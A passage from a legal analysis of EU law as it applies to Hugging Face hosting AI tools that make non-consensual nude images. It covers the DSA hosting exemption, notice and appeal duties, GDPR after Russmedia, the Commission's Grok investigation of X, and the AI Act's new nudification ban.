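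Losing the exemption does not by itself make a host liable. Under the DSA's recitals (the explanatory notes that open an EU law), other EU and national rules determine liability. A French prosecutor would still have to prove complicity, and a victim would have to prove a breach of, for example, privacy law. A host that keeps the exemption can defeat either case without disputing complicity or the breach.

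### The conditions in Article 6

Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information that a user provides and asks it to store, as long as the host does not actually know of illegal activity or illegal content. For claims for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that finds out can keep the exemption by acting "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it, though Article 6 does not specify a number of hours.

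The exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the host's authority or control. The recitals give the example of a marketplace that sets its traders' prices. Hugging Face limits how long a Space can use its shared processors, but the Space author decides what the program does, so this exception probably doesn't apply.

Courts can also issue orders against a host that is exempt from liability. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a dispute about counterfeit and unauthorised goods, the Court of Justice accepted that a national court could order a marketplace to suspend a seller to prevent further infringements, but not to monitor all its customers' data. The case relied on an intellectual property directive, but Article 6 allows similar orders in other fields if national law provides for them. A woman whose colleague keeps making nudes of her might therefore get a court order against Hugging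 Face even if the company has done nothing wrong.

The DSA defines "illegal content" broadly, as information in any form that is illegal in itself or because it relates to an illegal activity. The examples in its recitals include the non-consensual sharing of private images and the sale of non-compliant products. Software can therefore be illegal content, but only if another law makes it illegal to offer. French criminal law mostly does not make undressing tools illegal to offer, but the AI Act's ban on nudification systems is much more likely to do so.

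### Models and Spaces as stored information

Uploaded files meet the hosting conditions fairly easily, because a user provides the model weights or the code of a Space and asks Hugging Face to store them. The DSA's recitals list cloud computing, web hosting and file sharing as examples of hosting.

It is hard to decide what makes a model illegal. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and pointed out that an AI system can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool. If a model has memorised a photograph of child abuse and can reproduce it, one can reasonably argue that the host is storing that photograph in another form. But a general image editor contains no picture of the colleague in the three test cases. The illegal image is created only when somebody uploads her photograph and asks for it.

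Article 6 is easier to apply to content than to tools. A moderator can often tell whether an image is illegal by looking at it, but the legality of a tool may depend on what thousands of people do with it. That makes it much harder to say what Hugging Face would have to know about a tool before it lost the exemption. The company is still a host in these cases, since model weights are information from a user.

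### Images made on demand

The Article 6 exemption fits the images a Space returns less well than it fits the Space itself. Hugging Face's computers create each image in seconds and usually keep no copy. To be exempt, Hugging Face would need to show that a user provided the image and that the company was storing it.

Much of the recent writing on generative AI and the DSA is about chatbots. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) argues that the European Commission may be able to act against a platform such as X but not necessarily against Grok, the AI system built into it. It explains that the DSA's categories assume a service handles third-party content, while a chatbot writes its own. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* also complains that EU law treats platforms and AI systems differently and leaves responsibility for content unclear.

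Hugging Face is in a better position on this point than a chatbot company such as xAI, which built Grok, because Hugging Face typically did not train the model in a Space. The visitor provides the photograph and the prompt, the Space's author provides the code, and another user may have provided the weights. A claimant could argue that none of these people provided the finished nude, because it did not exist until Hugging Face's processors computed it. This argument is not very convincing, because ordinary web hosts also run their customers' programs, and the pages those programs generate are still the customers' content.

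Storage is the weaker part of Hugging Face's argument. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and their custom GPTs, which are shareable versions of the chatbot that users configure. A Space is much like a custom GPT, so their reasoning supports treating the Space as hosted information. They also argue that people who type a search query implicitly ask the service to store it, because a modern search engine needs the stored query to work as they expect. By the same logic, a visitor to a Space asks Hugging Face to hold a photograph while the model edits it. But it is a stretch to call this "storage" when the service keeps the picture for ten seconds and the visitor came for the editing.

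*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it contentious whether the DSA covers language models at all, and says the answer depends partly on how they store and provide inputs and outputs. If the same is true of image models, the DSA could apply to one Space and not to another with an identical model. A Space that saves its results to permanent storage would look more like a host than one that discards them.

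The DSA's other exemptions don't cover a tool that undresses the person in a photograph, because the tool modifies the photograph. The exemptions for "mere conduits", such as internet access providers, and for caching (storing temporary copies to speed up delivery) both require the provider not to modify the information it transmits.

A court could divide the service in two, since the DSA's recitals allow its rules to apply to some of a company's services and not others. Hugging Face would then be an exempt host for the code and weights, but would have no exemption for running the model. Alternatively, a court could treat running the model as part of hosting, because the recitals name cloud computing as a hosting service and cloud computing involves running customers' programs. The second reading seems somewhat more natural for a Space whose author rents a processor, as that is an ordinary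 cloud contract. It is less natural when Hugging Face provides free computing time directly to visitors, who have no contract with the author. Under the recitals, classification also depends on a service's technical functions, case by case, so neither reading is safe to rely on.

### When a host stops being neutral

According to the Court of Justice, a host can also lose the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, instead of providing its service neutrally through "merely technical and automatic processing". The DSA's recitals repeat this test.

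*L'Oréal v eBay* shows roughly when a host becomes active. eBay was not active merely because it stored sellers' offers, set the terms of its service, took a percentage of sales and gave customers general information. It would be active if it helped sellers improve the presentation of particular offers or promoted them, and it would then lose the exemption only for those offers.

Lending processors looks neutral on this test. Hugging Face's system assigns them automatically, without anyone looking at the photograph, and charging for them is no more of a problem than eBay's commission. Hugging Face can stop a Space from running, but "control" has to mean more than that, because every host can delete what it stores. The lending could stop being neutral if Hugging Face gave a Space one of the processor grants that authors can apply for. An employee who read about an undressing tool and then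 approved free hardware for it would be helping that particular tool, much as eBay might help a particular seller.

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes ready-made Hugging Face widgets that let visitors generate images directly on a model's page. The uploader provided the model's weights, and Hugging Face supplied the interface and the computing. Hugging Face switched the widgets on by default for public models, although the models' owners could change the settings. Such a widget would be harder to call mere storage than a Space whose author wrote the interface. The company could still argue that it treats every model alike and does not choose what the widget produces.

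In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), two copyright cases decided together, the Court held that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations were not enough to give YouTube knowledge of specific illegal videos. The DSA's recitals now include the same rule. Hugging Face's default ranking would therefore be safe if it is automatic, even if it puts an unfiltered image editor at the top. But if staff hand-picked an undressing Space for a list of recommended tools, that would be promotion in the *eBay* sense.

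The Court also held in *YouTube and Cyando* that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows, or ought to know, in a general sense that users are sharing protected works illegally and fails to take the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take. The platform then can't rely on the hosting exemption. YouTube had content recognition software and a special procedure for reporting infringements, whereas Hugging Face, as far as outsiders can tell, had no platform-wide filter on its image tools in July 2026. A claimant could argue that Hugging Face knew in general what people did with those tools and chose to do nothing effective.

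This argument probably does not work outside copyright. The Court was interpreting "communication to the public", a specific act in copyright law, and criminal laws on sexual deepfakes have no exact equivalent. Even in copyright cases, the facts may be hard to establish. The publisher Elsevier claimed that 90% to 96% of the files available on Cyando's file-sharing service were illegal, while Cyando put the figure at 1.1% of files accessed, and the Court left the dispute to the German courts. The AI Forensics figures, which come from the researchers' own Spaces, would not settle the question for Hugging Face either. Still, a court that wanted to hold Hugging Face responsible for careless design would probably find this part of the judgment useful.

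### What counts as actual knowledge

Knowledge removes a host's exemption only if it is specific. The operative part of the judgment, reproduced in *CJEU Joined Cases C-682/18 and C-683/18* by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), requires knowledge or awareness of "specific illegal acts" by users. Under the DSA's recitals, a host does not have actual knowledge merely because it is aware that people also use its service to store illegal content.

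A host can gain knowledge of illegal content from its own investigation or from a complaint, which the DSA calls a notice. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, a notice gives a host actual knowledge of an item if a diligent host could identify the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An exact address helps a lot, but the host also has to be able to see why the item is illegal.

| What Hugging Face learns | Likely effect on the exemption |
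|---|---|
| Most popular image editors will undress people | None, because this is general awareness |
| The address of a general editor that will undress people | None, unless offering the editor is itself illegal |
| The address of a posted nude, with a credible statement from the woman shown that it is fake and she did not consent | Must act quickly in countries where posting it is illegal |
| An account name, with evidence that its owner makes and posts such images | Must act quickly against that activity |
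| The address of a Space advertised for undressing people | Must act quickly if offering the Space is illegal |

The AI Forensics report mostly belongs in the first row. Bouchaud and Semenzin give percentages and describe kinds of tools, but their text does not list the addresses of individual Spaces. A host could not tell from the figure of seven models out of nine which Space it had to remove.

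The published report alone probably did not end the exemption for any Space, even for damages claims, where awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. A claimant could make a decent argument that a diligent company would have repeated the researchers' search for Spaces with an adult-content tag the same afternoon. But the Court of Justice has said that the awareness test also refers to specific illegal information, and Article 8 of the DSA rules out a general duty to look for it. Once an employee ran the search and read a page advertising an undressing tool, the company would have specific knowledge of that page.

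What AI Forensics told the company privately before publication could matter more than what it published. The company would be in a much worse position if those private messages included a list of addresses or the results of the automated detector from August.

After Transformer sent Hugging Face the exact addresses of models in July 2025, the company could no longer claim not to know about them, though their illegality would still have to be clear from the pages. Its head of communications had asked for specific reports, but did not answer when asked whether the company was also looking for such material itself. Asking for specifics makes legal sense, because Article 6 requires little of a host until it receives them.

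In Case B, the Space's description states that it undresses people. Hugging Face does not know this merely because it hosts the description, but a moderator who reads it needs very little legal analysis. A vague complaint that would be useless against a general-purpose image editor could therefore be enough here, provided it leads the moderator to the right page.

### Looking for illegal content

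Article 8 forbids authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. Authorities can still require monitoring in a specific case, for example to stop one user from repeating an offence. Hugging Face could cite Article 8 to explain why it was not obliged to have a filter, but the article does not prevent the company from scanning prompts or images voluntarily.

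Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. This settles companies' earlier worry that checking content would make them "active" and so disqualify them. The Court had already reached much the same result for YouTube's copyright detection software. Under the recitals, automated tools should be reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible.

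Article 7 protects a host that searches for illegal content, but the host still gains actual knowledge of whatever it finds. If Hugging Face ran a detector like the one from AI Forensics, it would have to deal with any illegal Spaces that its staff confirmed, whereas it could remain exempt for those Spaces if it ran no detector. A company that only wanted to minimise its liability under Article 6 would therefore have a reason not to look. This is partly why other laws that impose their own duties, such as data protection law, are important here.

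### Who is responsible for the photograph

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what others do with it. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to process the data. Two parties can be joint controllers with different shares of responsibility. A "processor" only handles data for a controller and has fewer duties.

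In the test cases, the user decides to turn his colleague's photograph into a nude, so he is an obvious candidate for controller. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which might cover him while he keeps the picture to himself, but the exemption does not cover companies that provide the means. In Cases A and B, the Space author decides how the program treats the photograph and whether it keeps a copy, so the author is probably a controller too. Hugging Face would normally argue that it is only a processor, as a cloud company usually is for its customers.

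That argument became riskier on 2 December 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian online marketplace. In August 2018, an unidentified person had placed an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread to other websites. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the decision because it considered Russmedia a mere host. According to the Court of Justice's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties.

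According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), those duties require the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before publishing them. The operator must check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures to prevent unlawful copying. Deleting the advertisement within an hour, which should have been quick enough under the hosting rules, did not satisfy these duties.

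Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the Court treated Russmedia as a controller because its terms gave it wide rights to use, modify and pass on the content for its own purposes. Russmedia also set the parameters for distributing advertisements and let people post them anonymously. Woods thinks the Court may have listed these factors as alternatives, so that any one could be enough. Woods also thinks the ruling could in principle apply to non-consensual intimate images.

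Hugging Face does some comparable things. It chooses the default order of Spaces, offers free processor time to visitors who have not logged in, and sells more time to those who run out. A claimant could argue that it influences the processing of photographs for its own commercial purposes. This fits the broad reading of the judgment in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital* (Fritz and Pfleger, 2025), which predicts effects far beyond the facts of the case. A commentary on LexBlog, a legal blogging site, however, warns against drawing general conclusions from a severe privacy breach on one marketplace.

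The narrower view is more convincing for private image edits. Russmedia was responsible because it made the advertisement available to the public, whereas a Space returns the image to one visitor. Also, a photograph of a clothed colleague is not normally sensitive data. It becomes part of something sensitive only when the visitor asks for a nude, so checking the photograph alone would not reveal a problem.

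*Russmedia* looks much more relevant to material that Hugging Face publishes. The closest match is a nude deepfake of a real woman in a discussion thread or among the sample images on a Space's page. Woods considers such images clearly sensitive. A model's page that names a real woman and offers to make pornography of her might also contain sensitive data, because the Court treated false claims about someone's sex life as sensitive.

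The ruling may not carry over to the DSA. The Court relied on wording in the e-Commerce Directive that excluded data protection from the directive's scope, while Woods notes that the DSA applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. This difference probably won't help a host, however, because the DSA's recitals also state that only data protection rules govern the protection of personal data. The bigger problem is practical, because it is hard to see how a site could find the sensitive items without scanning all of them. The Court held that checking advertisements in advance was not general monitoring, but didn't explain further. If a host does scan, Article 7 should preserve its exemption, because the article covers measures to comply with EU law as well as voluntary ones.

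*Russmedia* removes the exemption only for breaches of the GDPR. Hugging Face could lose a data protection claim over a posted deepfake and still rely on Article 6 to defend against a different claim over the same image.

### Applying the exemption to the three cases

In Case A, Hugging Face is probably exempt for storing the general editor's code and weights. It is uncertain whether the exemption also covers the nude that its processors make. If it does, the company stays exempt until it learns of specific illegal activity. If the colleague reports that a named account is using the editor to make and post nudes of her, Hugging Face would have to act against the account, but could leave the editor up for everyone else unless offering it is illegal. If the user never logged in, there is no account to suspend, and restricting the Space may be the only step that works.

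If the exemption does not cover the image, Hugging Face would have to defend itself under ordinary law. Losing the exemption would make little difference to a charge of complicity in France, because the prosecutor has to prove knowledge anyway. It could matter more in a civil claim that the company was negligent in letting strangers use an unfiltered editor for free.

Case B begins in the same way, since an author's bad intentions do not automatically become the host's. But Hugging Face could easily lose its exemption for the Space, because anyone at the company who reads the description learns what the tool is for. Before 2 December 2026 the company could argue that it had found a tool that was distasteful but not illegal. That argument is much weaker now that the AI Act's ban applies. If Hugging Face reads the page and leaves the Space running, it would probably lose the exemption. It would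 also lose its neutrality if it featured the Space or gave it a processor grant. A court would then decide whether the company was liable under criminal, civil or data protection law.

Hugging Face's claim to the exemption is strongest in Case C. It stores a file that a user uploaded and sends it to people who request it. The colleague's photograph and the nude never reach its computers, so a complaint about them would not identify anything illegal on the site. The company would have to act if it learned that the weights themselves were illegal to offer, for instance because someone had adapted them specifically to undress people. *Russmedia* would matter little for general-purpose weights, which contain nothing about the colleague, but it could matter more if the user had trained a model on her photographs and published it under her name.

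## What the Digital Services Act requires of Hugging Face

Under the DSA, hosts have duties even when they are exempt from liability for what users upload. These duties cover how a host receives reports of illegal content, how carefully it decides on them and what it tells the public. A regulator can fine a host for neglecting them without proving that any particular image was illegal. The duties depend on the type and size of the service. Only the largest services have to examine how their own design might cause harm, and Hugging Face is not on the official list of them.

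### Duties by tier

| Type of service | Main duties (DSA articles) | Does Hugging Face have them? |
|---|---|---|
| All online intermediaries | Contact points (11–12), clear terms and diligent enforcement (14), a yearly moderation report (15) | Yes |
| All hosting services | A way to report illegal content (16), reasons for removals (17), reports of suspected serious crimes (18) | Yes |
| Online platforms | Appeals (20–21), priority for trusted flaggers (22), suspension of repeat offenders (23), user figures and a public record of decisions (24), protection of minors (28) | Yes, for what it shows the public |
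| Services with 45 million monthly EU users | Assessing and reducing systemic risks (34–35) | No |

An online platform is a host that also distributes information from its users to the public, as Hugging Face does with public models, Spaces and posts. The platform duties fit less well for private repositories and for images that a Space returns to a single visitor.

Article 14 requires a company to explain in its terms what it restricts and to enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for everyone's rights. This probably obliges the company to act on clear examples of banned content that it knows about, since knowingly leaving them online is hardly diligent enforcement. Lawyers could, however, read the article as only protecting uploaders against arbitrary removals. The best evidence against Hugging Face on this point is that it at first removed only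 some of the pornographic celebrity models that Transformer reported in July 2025. The lack of filters that AI Forensics found is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face's policy does not require Space authors to filter nudity.

Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or prosecutors. It only has to pass on what it learns. The DSA's recitals give child sexual abuse offences as an example of such a crime. A nude deepfake of an adult would not normally trigger this duty, though it might if the report also described stalking or threats.

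### Where Hugging Face fits

Arcom (2025), the French regulator for broadcasting and online platforms, treats Hugging Face as an online platform that is apparently established in France. The company's French arm, Hugging Face S.A.S., has an office in Paris. In comments on draft EU reporting rules, Hugging Face (2023) described itself as based in both the United States and France.

Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from publishing moderation reports and from most of the platform duties. Hugging Face is almost certainly too big for this exemption. It published a report for 2024, which Arcom compared with those of 48 other French services.

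Hugging Face counted 5,236 notices of illegal content in that report. It also took 38,572 moderation measures on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, about seven for every notice. Some of its detection was automatic. The company therefore looks for violations itself as well as responding to complaints, but Arcom does not say what the measures were about, and many could have concerned spam or malicious code.

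Arcom complained that Hugging Face's report, like those of several other services, gave figures for only some of the official orders it should have covered. Readers can't tell whether these companies received no other orders or left them out. Later reports should be easier to compare because a standard template became compulsory for data from July 2025. The first reports using it were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). If the yearly schedule holds, figures covering the AI Forensics study and its aftermath will be due by the end of February 2027.

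Online platforms must also send their moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page describes it as updating almost in real time. On 7 December 2025 the database listed 20 French platforms, but not Hugging Face. Arcom told the missing platforms to join without delay. Until Hugging Face joins, outsiders cannot use the database to see what happened to a reported Space.

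Hugging Face's size in the EU is harder to establish. Every online platform must publish its average monthly active EU users at least every six months, but no such figure for Hugging Face is easy to find. The company's total of more than 18 million users is a worldwide count since 2016. Even if all of them were active in the EU every month, Hugging Face would need about 27 million more to reach the threshold.

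Those extra people would not need accounts, because the DSA also counts people who only look at a platform's content. LinkedIn, for example, reports 45.2 million logged-in EU users a month and 132.5 million logged-out visits, according to the European Commission's list of very large services. Hugging Face probably has fewer than 45 million monthly EU users, but its number of account holders doesn't prove that. The Commission can use other information if a company's own figure looks wrong, and according to its list, it determined Pornhub's figure itself.

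Hugging Face was not on that list when the Commission updated it on 6 November 2026. The newest additions, from 31 August, were ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox, which brought the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The law firm sees the choice of ChatGPT and Roblox as a sign that the Commission is willing to apply the rules to new kinds of service. Being an AI company clearly does not exempt Hugging Face. But Roblox qualified with 46.6 million users, and the DSA does not let the Commission designate a much smaller service on the grounds that it is risky.

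### One notice about Case B

Suppose the colleague in Case B finds the Space that somebody used to make a fake nude image of her, and its page advertises that it makes such images. Article 16 lets anyone report it, whether or not they use Hugging Face. Her notice should give the address of the Space, explain why she considers it illegal, and include her name, her email address and a statement that she is acting in good faith. She could leave out her name and email address if she were reporting child sexual abuse material.

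Hugging Face must provide an electronic reporting form that is easy to find and use. Its standard button for reporting a repository fits this requirement poorly because it opens a public discussion. The DSA does not expressly forbid public notices, but under Article 17, a host explaining a removal to an uploader may identify the person who complained only if this is strictly necessary. A system that shows the complaint to the Space's author from the start is hard to reconcile with that rule. Hugging Face may have counted notices from other channels too, since it accepts complaints by email.

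The company must confirm that it received her notice, decide without undue delay and tell her the result. The DSA sets no deadline in hours. The median time in most of the French reports was well under 48 hours, and Arcom questioned whether services that took eight days or more were being diligent. Hugging Face would struggle to justify taking two weeks to decide about a page that openly offers to undress people.

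The moderator could remove the Space because it is illegal or because it breaks Hugging Face's terms. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's ban has made illegality much easier to argue. The terms would still be the simpler ground, because they apply in every country and the company can interpret them itself. Hugging Face has shown that it prefers this approach. In its comments on the draft rules, it objected to making service providers decide "whether something is technically illegal or not". It can't entirely avoid the question of legality, since notices under Article 16 are allegations of illegality and may end the liability exemption.

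Other French services also rely mainly on their terms when they moderate on their own initiative. In the period Arcom studied, those with substantial figures took more than 22 million such measures under their terms and about 2.5 million because content was illegal.

If Hugging Face removes the Space, it must tell the author which rule the Space broke, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how to appeal. It must do the same if it only lowers the Space's ranking, because the DSA also treats reduced visibility as a restriction.

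The author then has at least six months to appeal to the company for free, and Hugging Face cannot leave the decision entirely to software. If the company rejects the colleague's notice, she can appeal in the same way. In 2024, Hugging Face took a median of a few days to decide appeals. Appeals often succeed on other platforms. Seven French platforms reversed between 30% and 65% of the decisions that users challenged, and the dating app happn reversed nearly 84%.

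Whoever loses can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right* notes that Hugging Face has committed to taking part. These bodies cannot issue binding decisions, so the colleague or the author might still need to go to court.

A trusted flagger could have sent the same notice and had it handled with priority, though the host would still have made the decision. Trusted flaggers are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in finding illegal content. None of the French reports for 2024 mentioned a trusted flagger, because regulators had only begun to appoint them.

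Removing one Space may not achieve much if other users have duplicated it, since each copy has a different address. Article 23 requires platforms to warn users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content and then suspend them for a reasonable time, which helps if the same author keeps uploading such tools. French platforms seem to apply this rule very unevenly. The forum jeuxvideo.com reported 38,439 bans for repeatedly posting illegal content, while the next most active service, the online shop Cdiscount, reported 381 suspensions or closures. Most of the uploaders Transformer identified in 2025 still had Hugging Face accounts a year later. It is debatable whether their files were "manifestly" illegal, because French law mostly punishes sharing a deepfake, not supplying the tool.

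### Why Case A is harder

The colleague could send an equally careful notice about the general image editor in Case A, with its address and a screenshot of the result, but a moderator who opened the page would find an ordinary photo editor. Offering the editor is not illegal unless the AI Act's ban covers it, and it does not clearly break the content policy. Hugging Face could reject the notice and still follow the procedure correctly.

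Hugging Face could also remove the editor voluntarily, but it would then have to tell the author which rule the editor broke. The author could reply that hundreds of other editors without a filter remain online. That would be a decent argument under Article 14, which requires objective enforcement.

A notice about the nude itself would be even less effective, because a Space normally sends the picture to the visitor's browser without storing it, leaving no web address to report and nothing to remove. The colleague can report the person who made it if she knows his account name. Typing a request into an image editor probably does not count as "providing" illegal content under Article 23, but Hugging Face's own terms would allow it to ban him anyway.

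Hugging Face could solve much of this problem by changing its terms. If the terms required every public image editor to have a nudity or consent check, the lack of one would itself break the rules. Moderators could then handle Case A much like Case B, and Article 14 would require the company to enforce the rule diligently. But the DSA doesn't require a platform of Hugging Face's apparent size to adopt such a rule to protect adults.

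Article 28 provides a better argument where children are concerned. It requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Hugging Face allows accounts from age 13, and many Spaces need no account. A regulator could reasonably say that a free, unfiltered image editor is not safe for a 13-year-old, who might make sexual images with it or be talked into uploading a photograph of herself. A filter would be proportionate because it would not require checking anyone's age, and under Article 28 platforms need not collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

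Article 28 is less certain to protect a girl who has never visited Hugging Face but whose classmate uploads her picture. The article refers to minors' safety "on" the service, and only her photograph is on it. If the article does protect her, the roughly 53 requests for sexual images of minors that AI Forensics logged in one week are important evidence. A filter introduced for children would also protect many adults if it blocked all nudity instead of estimating ages.

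In Case C, Hugging Face must handle a notice about the weights as it would one about a Space. If the model was adapted to undress people, according to its description, the notice is about as strong as in Case B. General-purpose weights raise the same difficulty as the general editor. The arguments under Article 28 are weaker because Hugging Face supplies neither the interface nor the computing.

### Who supervises

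Under the DSA, the country where a company has its main establishment supervises it for the whole EU. The main establishment is the place where the company's head office or registered office exercises its main financial functions and operational control. If that is Paris, the French regulator Arcom supervises Hugging Face, and the German regulator, for example, cannot fine it.

Hugging Face would gain little from arguing that no EU office controls the service, an argument it could conceivably make because users' contracts are with the American company. A provider with no EU establishment has to appoint a legal representative in a member state, whose regulator then supervises it. The Dutch regulator supervises Roblox for this reason. If a provider does not appoint anyone, any member state can act.

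Arcom oversees nearly all the duties that apply to Hugging Face. The main exception is Article 18, on reporting suspected crimes to the authorities. The French data protection and consumer authorities handle certain rules on advertising and marketplaces.

If Hugging Face ignored the colleague's notice, she could complain under Article 53 to the regulator in her own country, which would pass the complaint to Arcom where appropriate. Only "recipients" of the service and organisations acting for them can complain, so she might have to show that she had used Hugging Face, though visiting the site to find the tool would probably be enough. Her complaint would have to be about a breach of the DSA, such as an unanswered notice. Article 54 also lets recipients claim compensation for damage caused by such a breach. A regulator in another country can also formally ask Arcom to look into a suspected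 breach, and Arcom then has two months to give its assessment.

Arcom normally has to give a company formal notice to comply before fining it. The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, and daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover. If Nvidia completes its purchase, whose turnover counts could be disputed. So far Arcom has emphasised cooperation, holding workshops and individual meetings for the companies it supervises, but it has warned that a missing or incomplete moderation report can lead to a fine. Breaches of some of these duties can also count towards the French criminal offence for platforms that knowingly allow illicit transactions.

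Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining the AI Forensics findings in July 2026. But under the DSA, the Commission can investigate and fine only services that it has designated as very large. Its powers over Hugging Face are more limited. It can request user figures, discuss the case with Arcom and the other national regulators, and step in if they disagree about a cross-border complaint.

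### The case against X over Grok

The Commission's case against X is the closest DSA precedent on nudification. In late December 2025, X users became able to have Grok alter a photograph and post the result. DSA Observatory's *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that people made three million sexualised images this way in 11 days, including more than 20,000 depicting minors.

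On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended an older investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommendation systems. According to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), the Grok investigation relies on Articles 34 and 35.

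Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large services. X has 115.1 million monthly EU users. If it had 40 million, the Commission could not have brought its case against X, and the Irish regulator, which supervises X's other duties, would have had to rely on rules about notices, terms and minors. Arcom has to rely on those same rules for Hugging Face. A claim that Hugging Face should have tested its image tools before people abused them would have a clear basis in Articles 34 and 35 if they applied to it, but it has much less basis in Hugging Face's current duties.

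Another difference is that Grok's images appeared on a public social network, while a Space normally returns its image to one person, so the risk of spreading illegal content is easier to show for X. Articles 34 and 35 would still be useful against private image tools because they also cover harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and the protection of minors.

Designation would not have guaranteed a proper risk assessment. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Hugging Face would find it harder to leave Spaces out of such a report, since Spaces are part of the Hugging Face website.

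If Hugging Face did reach 45 million users, it would have four months after designation to comply. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission criticised Meta for failing to learn from a known risk of scam advertisements and called for risk assessments based on the best available evidence. A Hugging Face risk assessment that ignored the AI Forensics study would probably attract the same criticism. Designation can also end, as it did in 2025 for the adult webcam site Stripchat, which had too few users. The extra duties stopped applying to Stripchat four months later.

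The Grok case was still undecided in early December 2026. On 3 December, Vergnolle said its outcome could still shape the future of the DSA. The European Commission's list, last updated on 6 November, showed no preliminary findings, the stage at which the Commission sets out the suspected breaches and the company can inspect the file and reply. The Commission accepted an action plan from X in July, but this followed an earlier fine for other breaches, as dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) explains.

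The delay is not unusual. The Commission lists three DSA fines. It fined the shopping platform Temu about 19 months after opening proceedings, X after about 24 months in an earlier case, and AliExpress after about 28 months. At that pace, any fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

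## The AI Act's ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, along with systems that make CSAM. The ban applies to the tool itself, even if every user keeps the pictures private. It does not mention companies that host other people's tools, and Hugging Face probably does not break it just by storing a Space. But the ban makes many undressing tools illegal to offer, so the company can more easily lose its exemption as a host.

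### From Grok to the Digital Omnibus

The ban followed a scandal that began when Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature in late December 2025. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that within days people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real women and girls, and that regulators considered some of the images CSAM. AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate works out at about 270,000 a day, so the two groups must have counted very differently. A European Commission spokesperson called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

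The AI Act did not ban the tool, even though the images may have been clearly illegal. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its obligations. The proposal did not include a ban on nudification, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Several governments and political groups in the European Parliament wanted to add one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In March 2026 the Council adopted a negotiating position that covered nudifier apps and AI-generated CSAM, while Parliament's version focused on non-consensual intimate content.

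Briefly reports that EU lawmakers reached a political deal on 11 March. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the agreement between the two institutions to 7 May, so the March deal was apparently within Parliament. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, the day before AI Forensics published its study of Hugging Face, but the ban did not apply until 2 December. Legislators moved this fast partly because they attached the ban to a bill they were already negotiating.

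### What the ban covers

The amendment set out in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Both points forbid placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them.

Point (ba), which deals with NCII, covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular image. Agreeing to pose for a photograph, or posting one online, would not count as such consent.

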